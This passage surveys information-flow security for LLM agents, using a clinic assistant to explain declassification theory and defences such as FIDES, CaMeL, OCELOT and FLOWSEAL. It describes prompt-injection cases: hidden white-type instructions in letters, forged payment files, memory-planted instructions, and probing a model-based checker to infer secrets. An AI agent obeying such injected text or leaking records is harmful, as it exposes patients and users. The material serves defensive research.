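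### Policies that change while the system runs

Suppose the clinic's manager can lock a patient's file, perhaps because a former partner keeps calling to find out when the patient will be there. While the file is locked, the redactor may not influence Public. The clinic also doesn't want callers to know which files are locked.

Suppose a policy lets a redactor tell callers appointment times from a file, but forbids callers from learning whether the file is locked. These rules conflict, because a caller who hears a time learns that the file is not locked. The lock stays secret only if the redactor never tells callers anything. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke (2012), in *Noninterference with Local Policies*, call a permission useless if other parts of the policy prevent anyone from using it, and prove that removing useless permissions does not change which systems are secure.

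The clinic can avoid the problem by keeping the policy fixed and having the redactor check the lock. Information about the lock then reaches callers only through the redactor, and an intransitive policy can allow this flow. The clinic still has to decide what the redactor should return for a locked file.

Verification is also harder when the policy can change. Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke show that it is NP-complete for intransitive policies, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, though it remains manageable when there are few components. If every component may always know which others are currently allowed to influence it, verification is about as easy as for a fixed policy.

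There is also disagreement about what a changing policy means. Suppose the manager can open a line between the redactor and callers, but the policy never lets the manager influence either of them, even indirectly. Once the line is open, a caller who hears an appointment time also learns that the manager opened it. Eggert and van der Meyden point out that this is a leak if prohibitions take priority, but acceptable if permissions do, because the policy then allowed the redactor to reach the caller. They define a version of ta-security for each reading. In the stricter version, information may pass only if the sender and receiver could confirm that the permission is in force by pooling what they are allowed to know. They also note that the 2012 definition has the flaw van der Meyden found, because it is based on ipurge.

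### One context or several

Applying these definitions to an agent first requires deciding what counts as a component. A model's context is a natural choice, because anything in the context may affect anything the model writes from it.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has a single context that reads patient records and also writes replies to callers. An accurate policy must then include Clinical → model and model → Public. Now suppose a doctor records a diabetes diagnosis, the model writes a reply and the caller reads it. ipurge works backwards through this history, keeping the reply because the model may influence Public and the diagnosis because Clinical may influence the model. Nothing is deleted, so the system passes the test even if the reply contains the patient's whole file.

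In effect, the whole context has become the declassifier. The policy still prevents a record from affecting callers, but only until the model next writes something, and an agent writes all the time. The redactor no longer protects anything because the model's output can reach callers without passing through it.

An architecture that makes a language model the declassifier trusts it to hold back what callers should not know. That trust is misplaced, because a language model is far too complex for anyone to verify that it does this job. Eggert and colleagues describe architectures in which the trusted components are simple enough to verify. In Rushby's encryption device, these are the encryption unit and the bypass, and the parts on either side of them need no trust.

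Separate contexts make the policy meaningful again. A clinical context reads records and writes summaries for doctors. A caller context talks to the public and receives only public information, the caller's messages and whatever the redactor releases. The permissions that lead down to callers are now Clinical → redactor, redactor → caller context and caller context → Public. The clinical context has no permission to influence the caller context.

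Suppose the doctor records diabetes, the clinical context summarises the file, and the caller context writes a reply. ipurge works backwards from the caller, keeping the reply but deleting both the summary and the diagnosis. The reply must therefore be the same as if neither existed. This prevents the assistant from telling a diabetic patient to come fasting, unless the clinic permits the redactor to release that instruction as well.

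Both contexts can use the same language model, as long as its weights stay fixed and nothing else carries data from one context to the other. A shared memory, log or file store could carry data between them even if the policy diagram shows no connection. Eggert and colleagues note that systems often share resources to save money, which may make it unclear whether the implementation enforces the architecture. A shared job queue could also reveal the order of events in two separate contexts, as the clinic's shared table did.

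A design could use fewer resources by keeping one context and withdrawing its permission to write to callers as soon as it reads a record. This policy changes while the system runs, and it can fail in the same way as the manager's lock. Suppose a doctor can load a record into the context at any time, and callers aren't allowed to know when this happens. Then a caller who gets a reply learns that no doctor has loaded one yet. The design works only if callers are allowed to know when the context reads a record, for instance because it reads records only in response to their requests.

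These definitions also need adapting to a language model's random outputs. Eggert and van der Meyden suggest representing randomness as the actions of an extra component, which the policy must then include. For an agent, this component would supply the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. The test then compares runs that use the same random numbers. This is stricter than comparing output probabilities, because two runs can have equal probabilities and still produce different words from the same random numbers.

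Even with separate contexts, an intransitive policy restricts where information may be released but not how much. If the doctor records diabetes and then books a visit before the redactor acts, ipurge keeps both of the doctor's actions, so a redactor that sends callers the entire file would satisfy the policy. Rushby treats what the intermediate components must do as a separate problem, and Eggert and colleagues likewise say that these policies describe only the architecture of information flow.

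The clinic can narrow the gap by splitting Clinical into an appointments component and a records component, and letting only appointments influence the redactor. Van der Meyden (2012) studies such refinements, in which a designer divides a component and specifies the flows between its parts. If records cannot influence appointments, ipurge now deletes the diagnosis even when the redactor acts afterwards. The redactor could still release every appointment, so the clinic also needs rules about what the redactor may release and who can trigger a release.

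## Limits on what is released and on who can cause it

Information-flow security researchers Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sort declassification rules by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Intransitive noninterference, including the ipurge definition, restricts only where the release happens.

*Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (Menz, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) uses locks to control releases. In its example, a conference publishes its accepted papers only after the committee has decided. Each paper carries a rule that the public may see it if the lock "published" is open, and the software opens the lock after the publication date. The clinic could treat test results the same way, with a lock that opens once the doctor has discussed them with the patient. Observers may notice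 when a lock opens, so each lock also needs a policy on who may learn its state. Once a permitted release has shown the observer something new, the definition no longer requires the two runs to look alike, so limiting the amount released is left to a separate rule about "what".

### What the redactor may release

A "what" rule lists the expressions whose values the system may reveal. For instance, a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, but nothing else about it. Delimited release turns such a list into a condition on two runs. Let s and s′ be two possible secrets, and let e₁, …, eₙ be the permitted expressions. With the same public input in both runs,

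if eᵢ(s) = eᵢ(s′) for every i, then out_u(s) = out_u(s′).

If nothing may be released, the list is empty and the condition is ordinary noninterference. For an agent with random outputs, the two output distributions must be equal.

At the clinic, the only permitted expression is the time of the caller's next visit. Consider three possible patient files:

- File A: Tuesday at 10:00, diabetes
- File B: Tuesday at 10:00, sprained ankle
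- File C: Wednesday at 9:00, sprained ankle

Files A and B have the same time, so the caller must get the same reply for both. Replying "Tuesday at 10:00" for both satisfies the condition, but adding "please come fasting" only for file A violates it. Files A and C have different times, so the condition does not restrict that pair. This does not reveal the diagnosis, because any two diagnoses can occur with the same time. Across all pairs, the condition requires the reply to depend on nothing secret except the time, which rules out a redactor that sends the whole file.

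The rule must specify whether it permits release of the current appointment time or the one the doctor originally entered. Suppose the assistant can edit the appointment book, and it moves the visit to 10:01 if the patient has diabetes and to 10:02 if the patient has a sprained ankle. The redactor then releases only an appointment time, but the caller can infer the diagnosis from it. Delimited release catches this if it evaluates the permitted expression on the time the doctor originally entered, which is the same in both runs. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) has notation for both readings, with one form of agreement for the current values of program variables and another for the nth value received on an input channel. A 2018 version of this framework had a flawed proof, which Naumann has repaired and checked with the Rocq proof assistant.

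Delimited release also doesn't require the permitted expressions to be harmless. If the clinic sees cancer patients only on Thursday afternoons, the time of a visit may reveal the illness, and the definition allows it. Naumann makes a similar point about passwords. A policy that lets people learn whether a guess is right only for their first ten guesses protects the password only if there are many possible passwords. Ten guesses at a random four-digit code succeed 0.1% of the time. If the clinic instead identified callers by their month of birth, ten guesses would succeed 83% of the time.

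### Who can cause a release

Robust declassification requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) illustrates a violation with the statement p := u · s, where s is secret, p is public and the attacker can change u, which starts at zero. An attacker who only watches sees p = 0 whatever the secret is, but one who sets u to 1 sees the secret.

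Prompt injection can do the same to the clinic's redactor. Suppose a caller emails to ask about their own visit, which is on Friday, and attaches a referral letter. A line in white type tells the assistant to ask the redactor about another patient, Anna Berg. The caller then sees one of four replies:

| | Berg's visit is on Tuesday | Berg's visit is on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | "Friday" | "Friday" |
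| Letter with the hidden line | "Tuesday" | "Wednesday" |

The caller learns nothing about Berg's visit when the letter is ordinary but learns the day of the visit when the letter contains the hidden line, so the assistant violates robust declassification.

All four runs are needed to establish this. The left column alone shows that the letter changed the reply, but it might have done so by telling the assistant to say "Tuesday" to everyone, which reveals nothing about Berg. The bottom row alone shows that the reply depends on Berg's visit, but an ordinary letter might have revealed that too. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, defines a declassification as a violation of noninterference, so detecting one takes two runs with different secrets. Detecting an attacker's influence over it takes a second pair with a different attack. Write out(a, s) for what the attacker sees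 under attack a when the secret is s. The standard test is then:

if out(a, s) = out(a, s′), then out(a′, s) = out(a′, s′).

Delimited release would allow this attack if the permitted expressions included every patient's appointment time. The clinic could permit the release of only the caller's own appointment time, but the caller's identity must come from a source the attacker cannot write to, such as a check of the phone number. If the assistant infers the caller's identity from the letter, the attacker can still choose whose time is released.

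The four-run test can also raise false alarms. Suppose attack a is a letter telling the assistant to reply only "thank you", and a′ is an ordinary letter. The caller learns nothing under a but learns the time of their own visit under a′, so the test reports a violation even though the assistant did nothing wrong. Kanniwadi and Myers call such attackers inept because they do not fully use their abilities, and criticise earlier definitions for needing complicated extra conditions to exclude them. A tester can avoid the problem by always using the ordinary letter as a. This is close to the original form of robust declassification, which compared each attacker with a passive version of itself.

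Cecchetti identifies two further shortcomings in earlier definitions. They cover only runs that finish, so they miss attackers who leak a secret by making the program hang. They also don't allow for endorsement. For example, if a receptionist accepts the visit requested in a letter, the letter may properly affect what the assistant later says about that visit. Cecchetti therefore compares partial runs, and only up to the point where an endorsement makes their trusted events differ.

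Two partial runs under the first attack may look the same so far but differ later, and the test would then no longer apply. Cecchetti gives a counterexample showing that a finite set of partial runs cannot always establish a violation of the version that tolerates leaks through hanging. For an agent with a fixed deadline, every run ends, and four complete runs are enough to establish a violation if its outputs are deterministic.

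### Endorsing what the sender could not read

Transparent endorsement swaps the roles of secrets and attacks, allowing a system to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could already read it. Kanniwadi and Myers explain it with a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a badly labelled program lets him set his own to "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer accepts it as a genuine bid, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price. This is an example of mauling, which means changing data as a function of other data one may be unable to see.

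The faulty program makes the auction less secure by using a stricter confidentiality label. It labels both bids so secret that neither bidder may read them. Because both variables are equally secret, the flow rules allow Alice's bid to be copied into Bob's variable. If Bob's bid were labelled as readable by Bob, the rules would forbid the copy.

An agent can make mauling easier because the attacker can describe the function in ordinary language. Suppose the clinic asks its assistant to collect offers for a laundry contract, and one supplier writes "one euro less than the lowest other offer". If the assistant calculates that amount and enters it as the supplier's bid, the supplier wins without seeing the other offers.

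Nonmalleable information flow requires both robust declassification and transparent endorsement. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, state the resulting rule for labels, which forbids declassifying or endorsing data that an attacker cannot read but can influence. A program cannot check every attacker separately, so in practice the rule requires data to be at least as trusted as it is secret. The rule assumes that attackers can read whatever they can write. Without this assumption, it would have to cover an attacker who can change everything and read nothing, and it would reject practically every release.

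The rule severely restricts an agent with a single context. Once the context holds a patient record and a referral letter, cautious label tracking marks everything the model writes as secret and untrusted, so the system may not release or endorse it. The redactor can still work if it reads the time directly from the appointment book and takes the patient's identity from a trusted source.

### Replacing the attacker with a weaker one

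Kanniwadi and Myers restate all these properties using the real-ideal method from cryptography. The idea is to show that an attacker gains nothing from some power, because a weaker attacker could have produced the same result. A program p has the property if

for every real attacker A there is an ideal attacker A′ such that p behaves the same with A as with A′.

Behaviour includes the program's trusted outputs and whatever the attacker can reveal about what it has learned. Suppose an attacker can read a variable that always contains 42. An ideal attacker who cannot read anything can also announce "42", so reading the variable gives no advantage. If the variable contained a secret, the ideal attacker could not announce the right value for every possible value of the secret.

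The properties differ only in what the ideal attacker may do:

| Property | Read public data? | Change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | Yes | No |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Yes, but only to values it supplies itself |

The attack on Berg's record fails the condition in the second row because the real attacker learns whether her visit is on Tuesday or Wednesday, while an ideal attacker who only watches sees "Friday" in both cases. The auction fails the condition in the last row because a bidder who has to name a number cannot always bid one more than Alice.

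This version of robust declassification also covers trusted outputs. An assistant that books whatever visit a letter requests therefore fails it, because the ideal attacker in this definition cannot change the letter. The assistant can still satisfy nonmalleable information flow, which lets an ideal attacker write a letter that names a time.

The main criticism of earlier definitions is that they depend on how a program is written. Suppose someone changes the faulty auctioneer to always return 0. Bob's bid no longer affects anything, but the program still contains endorsement statements. The original definition of nonmalleable information flow records these as events and rejects the program, although no observer could distinguish it from one that simply returns 0. The new definition accepts the modified program. It also needs no special rule for inept attackers, because an equally inept ideal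 attacker can imitate them.

Kanniwadi and Myers also prove in Rocq that programs accepted by their type system need protection only against attackers who act at declassification and endorsement statements, so auditors can concentrate on those statements. The proof covers a small programming language. It could apply to the program around a language model, but the model's weights contain no declassification statements to audit. The proof also requires exactly equal behaviour. Cryptographers use versions of noninterference that allow a small statistical difference, which would suit an agent's random outputs better.

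### Three declassifiers built for agents

*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a commercial system that checks an agent's actions against a policy and records them in a permanent log. The system sorts each field of an action into one of three tiers. Fields that a policy needs and that identify nobody leave the customer's software unchanged. Fields that a policy needs but that identify someone leave only as a projection, a value computed by a short fixed function. Fields that no policy needs stay in the customer's software. For an email, the system passes on the number of attachments and the domain of the recipient's address, but not the subject line. For a payment, it can pass on one bit indicating whether the payee is on an approved list.

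These projections act as the permitted expressions of delimited release, so the protection depends on the functions working correctly. One function was supposed to remove record numbers from file paths by replacing parts that looked like identifiers. It left "patient-record-778812" intact because the number was attached to other text. A test caught the mistake by searching the entire output for the original identifier, and the developers changed the function to drop the last part of the path.

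The design also relies on the customer's software to apply the projections, and on administrators to assign the tiers sensibly. Moving the subject line into the first tier would disclose it with every email, and no policy change or refused action would alert anyone. Customers can set a limit that administrators cannot raise, but it is off by default. Oswal reports that 8 of the 19 fields in the company's own reference set never leave in raw form, but does not measure leaks or completed tasks.

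Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, let a language model help decide what to release but do not trust its answer. The model marks the sensitive parts of each outgoing message and proposes whether to keep each part, remove it, blank it out, make it less precise, or replace it with a fixed template. An ordinary program then checks the proposal against written rules and counts the release against a budget. If the model gives a part no valid label, the program assumes the highest risk. To calculate how much of the budget a release uses, the program looks up a value for each operation in a table and multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how trusted the recipient is.

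Each release is counted in bits of min-entropy leakage, the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely the observer's best guess is to be correct afterward. In an illustrative example, a name counts as 1.2 bits and a date of birth as 1.4, and the limit is 4 bits. The total is multiplied by a factor that depends on the recipient. An airline's factor is 1, so sending it both counts as 2.6 bits, which is within the limit. A search service with a factor of 2 would raise the count to 5.2 bits, and the program would have to release less. An actual leak of 4 bits would make a correct guess 16 times as likely.

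The program guarantees that the charges never exceed the budget, even if an attacker controls the model. The cost table determines whether the information leaked also stays within the budget. Xie and Li estimated the table's entries using two language models as attackers, then tested them with two stronger ones. The charge was at least as large as the estimated leak in 92.1% of releases, and in 95.3% after they added a safety margin. On their own benchmark, OCELOT leaked an average of 0.31 bits per task and completed 91.3% of tasks, compared with 0.52 bits and 62.3% for CaMeL. On 200 tasks written by people and labelled independently of OCELOT's rules, OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4%.

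Xie and Li report that none of 22,585 runs exceeded 4 bits, which matters because an average of 0.31 bits could hide a few complete disclosures. The 4-bit result seems to refer to estimated leakage and not just to charges, because the share of runs above 4 bits rises to 14.3% when they remove the rule that treats unlabelled parts as high-risk. A stronger attacker might still infer more than the models they used. A budget limits how much is released but does not control who causes the release. An injected instruction that substitutes one patient for another may use no more of the budget than the legitimate request.

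FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, labels each piece of data with its owner and uses a program outside the agent to intercept every attempt to write or share. When the decision depends on meaning, the program has a language model make the final judgement in a separate call, outside the conversation, by comparing the protected records with the proposed output. That call excludes the caller's arguments and invented excuses, and the agent cannot skip it.

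The paper proves that the system does not pass protected data down to a lower tier, but the result still depends on this model call. In tests, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items and retained 72.4% utility on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. It reduced leakage from 52.2% to 0.5% in an attack where the adversary asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that disclosure looks like collaboration. The tests exclude prompt injection, which the paper leaves to other defences.

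| System | What decides | What the protection depends on | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field tiers | Fixed table and functions | Correct functions and sensible tiers | Not measured | Not measured |
| OCELOT | Program using a model's labels | Costs that cover the true leak | 0.27 to 0.49 bits on five benchmarks | 88.7 to 92.6% |
| FLOWSEAL | Separate model call | Correct judgement by the model | 0 to 3.3% of items | 72.4% |

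The leakage figures are not comparable because one measures how much easier a secret is to guess, the other counts disclosed items, and the benchmarks differ.

### When the declassifier is a model

Suppose we have proved that an agent obeys its release policy exactly as long as its model-based checker makes no mistakes. Let η be the chance of at least one mistake in a session. Until the first mistake, the agent behaves like an ideal agent whose checker never errs, so its output distribution is within total variation distance η of the ideal agent's. If two secrets agree on everything the policy permits the agent to release, the ideal agent's output distribution is the same for both, so the real agent's output distributions for the two secrets are at most 2η apart.

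This bound weakens quickly. If the checker errs independently in 1% of cases and a session needs 50 checks, η is about 0.39 and the bound is 0.79. The theorem then allows an observer to guess the secret correctly up to about 90% of the time. For the bound to be 0.01, the checker must err in at most about one case in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent tests with no errors.

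Even that would not be enough against an attacker, because a test measures the error rate on cases the tester chose, while an attacker looks for cases the checker gets wrong and can repeat one that works. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives the example of an earlier defence in which the agent's own model had to interpret a detailed set of consent rules. That defence leaked 1.9 to 3.0% of items under the attacks it was designed for, and 43.8 to 75.6% under three new ones. FLOWSEAL's separate call removes much of the attacker's influence, but the attacker may still affect the wording of the output that the call examines.

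A checker can also leak secrets without making any mistakes, just as CaMeL's blocked runs did. If it blocks only true statements about Anna Berg's health, a caller can propose one diagnosis after another until one is blocked, and so learn that it is true. The theorem therefore holds only if the checker's visible decisions also satisfy the release policy, which is a stronger condition than recognising sensitive text. Blocking every statement about Berg's health, true or false, would avoid this leak.

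OCELOT limits the damage from some errors. In the test with stronger attackers, its cost table underestimated the leakage from 7.9% of releases, but by only 0.06 bits on average. Ten releases would add about 0.05 bits of uncounted leakage. Missing or mislabelled data is more serious. Attacks designed to make the model omit or mislabel something got past the checks 1.7% of the time, so an attacker with 41 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Xie and Li's claim that a compromised model never causes silent leakage is stronger than this result supports.

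Restricting the model to a short list of fixed messages gives a firmer guarantee. If it must return one of k messages, and nothing else about the release depends on the secret, its choice can multiply an observer's chance of guessing the secret by at most k. Each release therefore leaks at most log₂ k bits, whatever the model does. For example, a choice among eight standard replies can leak 3 bits. A yes-or-no answer can leak only 1 bit, but if "yes" lets a free-text message through, that message can contain the whole record.

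## Proofs about runtimes that track labels

A runtime, the program around the model, can enforce a flow policy without relying on the model's judgement, because it can refuse a tool call whatever the model has written. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request can also happen because the model made a mistake or an attacker injected a prompt.

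### One request through the runtime

The runtime labels each input on arrival, labels the model's context with the join of the labels on everything in it, and checks the labels against the policy before each tool call. Each label has an integrity part (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality part (the clinic's tier). The join is untrusted if any of the labels is untrusted, and it takes the highest tier among them.

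Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's assistant to summarise a new referral letter and send the summary to a colleague, Dr Lind. The letter contains an instruction, in white type, to email the patient's file to an outside address.

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's request arrives | Trusted, Public | Trusted, Public |
| The assistant reads the letter | Untrusted, Clinical | Untrusted, Clinical |
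| The model writes a call that emails the file | Untrusted, Clinical | Untrusted, Clinical |

The call takes the label of the whole context. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two rules that a runtime can then apply:

- **Trusted-context rule:** a consequential call must come from a trusted context.
- **Reader rule:** data may go only to recipients who are allowed to read it.

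The email to the outside address violates both rules. The reader rule alone limits the damage from an injection but does not prevent one. The hidden line could still make the assistant send the file to the wrong doctor, because every doctor is allowed to read it.

The runtime also blocks what the doctor asked for. Dr Lind is allowed to read the summary, but the assistant writes the call after reading an untrusted letter, so the call violates the trusted-context rule. Under these rules, the assistant cannot take any consequential action after reading an outside letter.

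### FIDES hides the letter from the planning model

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps untrusted text out of the context in which the model plans. It handles the doctor's request as follows:

1. A tool returns the letter. Adding it would raise the context's label, so FIDES stores the letter in memory and shows the planning model only a name, `letter_1`.
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise `letter_1`. FIDES stores the answer as `summary_1` and labels it untrusted and Clinical.
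3. The planning model writes a call that sends `summary_1` to Dr Lind. FIDES replaces the name with the summary, checks the labels and sends the message.

The planning model has seen only the doctor's request, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted. The policy allows an untrusted message body as long as Dr Lind may read it. The hidden line can still spoil the summary, for instance by making the second model return an empty one, but it cannot add a recipient.

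This is not enough when the planning model's next step depends on the letter's contents, as when the doctor says "book a visit if the letter asks for one". FIDES can limit the second model to a yes or no answer, and it records this restriction in the answer's label. A policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, which gives the attacker control of one bit. Microsoft now offers FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework.

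Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *PerMIT* that FIDES has a noninterference guarantee for integrity. The trusted-context rule supports such a guarantee. Suppose two runs differ only in untrusted content, and the model always gives the same reply to the same text. Until the planning model reads untrusted text, it receives the same messages in both runs and makes the same choices. Once it has read some, its context stays untrusted, and the runtime refuses every later consequential call. Both runs therefore make the same consequential calls, although text passed by name may differ. The argument fails if untrusted content affects the labels or the number of hidden items, or if a policy accepts yes-or-no answers from untrusted text.

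The confidentiality guarantee is weaker. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which holds the sequence of tool calls fixed. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence on the stored data. For any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂,

if d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on it too.

This leaves out what an observer learns from seeing which sequence occurred. Suppose the clinic's assistant has two tools that take no arguments, one that sends the caller a leaflet about fasting and one that sends a leaflet about parking. The assistant reads a patient's record and sends the fasting leaflet only if the patient has diabetes. Neither leaflet contains anything from the record, and sending either has the same effect for every patient, so the assistant satisfies explicit secrecy. But a caller who receives the fasting leaflet learns that the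 patient has diabetes. Ten such choices in a row have 1,024 possible sequences, so they can reveal any number from 0 to 1,023.

Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with injected attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes, but the team rejected these after inspecting them by hand.

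This result is partly due to the labeling, which marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The test therefore shows that the runtime enforces its labels, but not that a clinic would label the right fields. The ordinary agent also resisted every attack once it had the same checks. Hiding the text mainly helps the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on. With them, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and the ordinary agent completed 37.5%.

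### CaMeL and the assignment that did not run

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the two models more strictly. The planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before anything untrusted arrives. For the doctor's request, the program might be:

1. `letter = read_letter()`
2. `summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", letter)`
3. `send(dr_lind, summary)`

An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A second model without tools answers the `ask_reader` call. The hidden line arrives too late to add a step to the program, but it can still change values. If the doctor asks the assistant to reply to whoever wrote the letter, the program takes the address from the letter, so the attacker can choose where the reply goes. CaMeL therefore also checks the origin of each value before a sensitive call.

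These checks matter even when the program is written before any untrusted data is read. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its checks off on a task that required following the instructions in a file precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the text in the file could determine which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded that separating the planning model from untrusted data should have stopped.

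CaMeL's developers left a formal proof to later work. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL of the kind a noninterference proof rules out.

The first leak is an implicit flow, like the one in the odd-or-even program from Sabelfeld and Myers. CaMeL catches the obvious case. If a program sends a message only when a patient has diabetes, the interpreter treats everything inside that condition as Clinical and refuses to send the message. But the condition can change a variable instead. Here is a version for the clinic, in which `a` and `b` both start as True and Public:

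| Program line | Patient has diabetes | Patient has no diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| `if diabetes: a = False` | `a` becomes False and Clinical | Line skipped; `a` stays True and Public |
| `if a: b = False` | Assignment skipped; `b` stays True and Public | `b` becomes False and Public |
| `if b: send("diabetes")` | Interpreter sends the message | Interpreter sends nothing |

In the left column, `b` is still Public because the program never wrote to it. But its value depends on the diagnosis, since the second line would have changed it if the patient did not have diabetes. An interpreter that tracks only the assignments that run cannot detect this dependence. Fenton described such programs in 1974.

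The usual remedy is to stop the program whenever a Clinical condition is about to change something Public. The program would stop at the first line and send nothing in the left column, but would finish in the right column. Whether it stops still depends on the diagnosis, so an observer who can tell whether it stopped may learn one bit.

The second leak, the untracked retry loop, lets an attacker collect such bits. Each new attempt starts with clean labels, even though the planning model has received error messages from the previous one. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but no theorem shows that the censoring is enough.

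*Language-Based Agent Control* argues that, to avoid such gaps, the retry logic and all other code around an agent must be in the same checked language as the code the agent writes. Its system, ELBA, does this in Haskell, whose type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run.

### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

The LLMbda calculus of Garby and colleagues also puts the retry loop inside the tracked program. It is a small functional programming language in which the conversation with the model is the only thing a program can change. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. Every reply gets at least that label, and a reply that is code also runs under it. The proof therefore needs no assumption about what a hostile reply may contain.

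Two commands control what the model sees. `fork` runs part of a program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. `clear` empties the conversation and removes the labels its messages had added. To handle the doctor's request, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, add the letter and ask for a summary. The copy and the summary both become untrusted and Clinical. The original conversation never contained the letter, so it stays trusted and Public. A programmer can separate a planning model from a reading model wherever a task needs it, instead of building the separation into the whole system.

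The interpreter also stops any program that would send a message to a Public conversation based on a condition labeled Clinical. Otherwise, later replies could depend on Clinical data but still be labeled Public.

A program can test whether a value may go to a given tier, and the result could leak the value's label. LLMbda prevents this by labeling the result with the tier being tested. If a program tests whether callers may see a value, the result is labeled Public, so callers can see it. But the result is "no" for both Staff and Clinical values, so callers cannot use it to tell them apart.

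Garby and colleagues prove termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code the model has just written. As explained earlier, this requires a third distribution that gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real distribution does for either secret. They construct it with an alternative set of evaluation rules. Whenever a label rises above the observer's tier, these rules skip the computation and return an empty placeholder. For a caller, the proof has three steps:

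1. The skipping version has the same output distribution whatever the patient's record contains, because it never uses anything above Public.
2. It gives every result that the caller can see at least as much probability as the real version does. The real version may get stuck in a Clinical computation that the skipping version passes over.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The skipping distribution is therefore the third distribution that the definition requires.

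### Endorsement without loss of confidentiality

The doctor may want the assistant to book the type of visit the letter requests. An LLMbda program can do this with `endorse`, which replaces the integrity part of a label and leaves the confidentiality part unchanged. The program could use a forked conversation to classify the letter as cardiology, psychiatry or general, and then endorse the answer, which changes its label from untrusted and Clinical to trusted and Clinical. The booking tool now accepts the answer, but the assistant is still not allowed to send it to a caller. If the program accepts only those three answers, the attacker can influence the booking by at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits.

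A second theorem guarantees that endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality. It applies the noninterference condition to observers who ignore the integrity part of every label. Clinical data therefore cannot affect what callers see, apart from whether the run finishes, regardless of what untrusted text an attacker chooses or how `endorse` is used.

Garby and colleagues point out that swapping the two parts of the label gives a theorem about declassification instead. The swapped theorem protects integrity while the program lowers confidentiality labels, so it would still hold if the clinic's redactor released a patient's whole file. To limit releases to appointment times, the clinic would need a separate proof about the redactor.

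### The Lean proof and the two successful attacks

Garby and colleagues wrote their definitions, proofs and interpreter in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their theorems are about the same interpreter that calls the model. This avoids the common problem of researchers proving a design secure when the code that implements it contains a mistake.

Lean cannot check the language model, so the proofs treat it as an unknown source of replies. Another theorem shows that if each reply is an independent random draw that depends only on the conversation so far, the interpreter produces exactly the probabilities in the noninterference proof. The theorem would not apply if a model provider carried text from one conversation into another, because `fork` would then no longer isolate the letter.

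To try LLMbda in practice, Garby and colleagues used it to write an agent called Randori. Randori first tests its program on an imitation of the bank, where every tool reply counts as trusted. Once the program works, Randori runs it on the benchmark's accounts. Failed attempts therefore happen before the agent has read anything untrusted.

The AgentDojo banking tests combine 16 tasks with 9 attacks. Garby and colleagues ran each combination three times on each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in two of them. Both runs used GPT-5.2 and the same task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request.

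These two payments are consistent with the proof. Randori's program endorsed the contents of the file, so the payment tool accepted them as trusted. After an endorsement, the theorem guarantees confidentiality but not integrity. The program could not have used labels to tell a real bill from a forged one, because both come from the same file and carry the same label. Without endorsement, the runtime blocks both the forged payment and the real one.

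The benchmark provides only weak evidence that the enforcement works. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that the agent's program would never use. The remaining 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks. On these combinations, CaMeL with its checks off did almost as well as the system with enforcement, resisting all 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and 138 of 141 with another model, MiMo-v2.5.

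*Language-Based Agent Control* reports a harder test. Models resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even without a policy, so Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova simulated successful injections. Whenever a subagent (a separate model call for part of a task) received the attacker's text, they removed the rest of its prompt, so the attacker's instruction was its only task. Without the policy, between 114 and 310 of 735 injections succeeded on each of the four models, and none succeeded with it. This is better evidence for a runtime meant to work even when the model obeys the attacker.

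### Memory that lasts between sessions

An attacker can also plant an instruction in an agent's memory through a single tool call and activate it in a later session, as in the Trojan Hippo attack. A runtime that labels only the current context would miss this if the agent's memory did not keep the labels.

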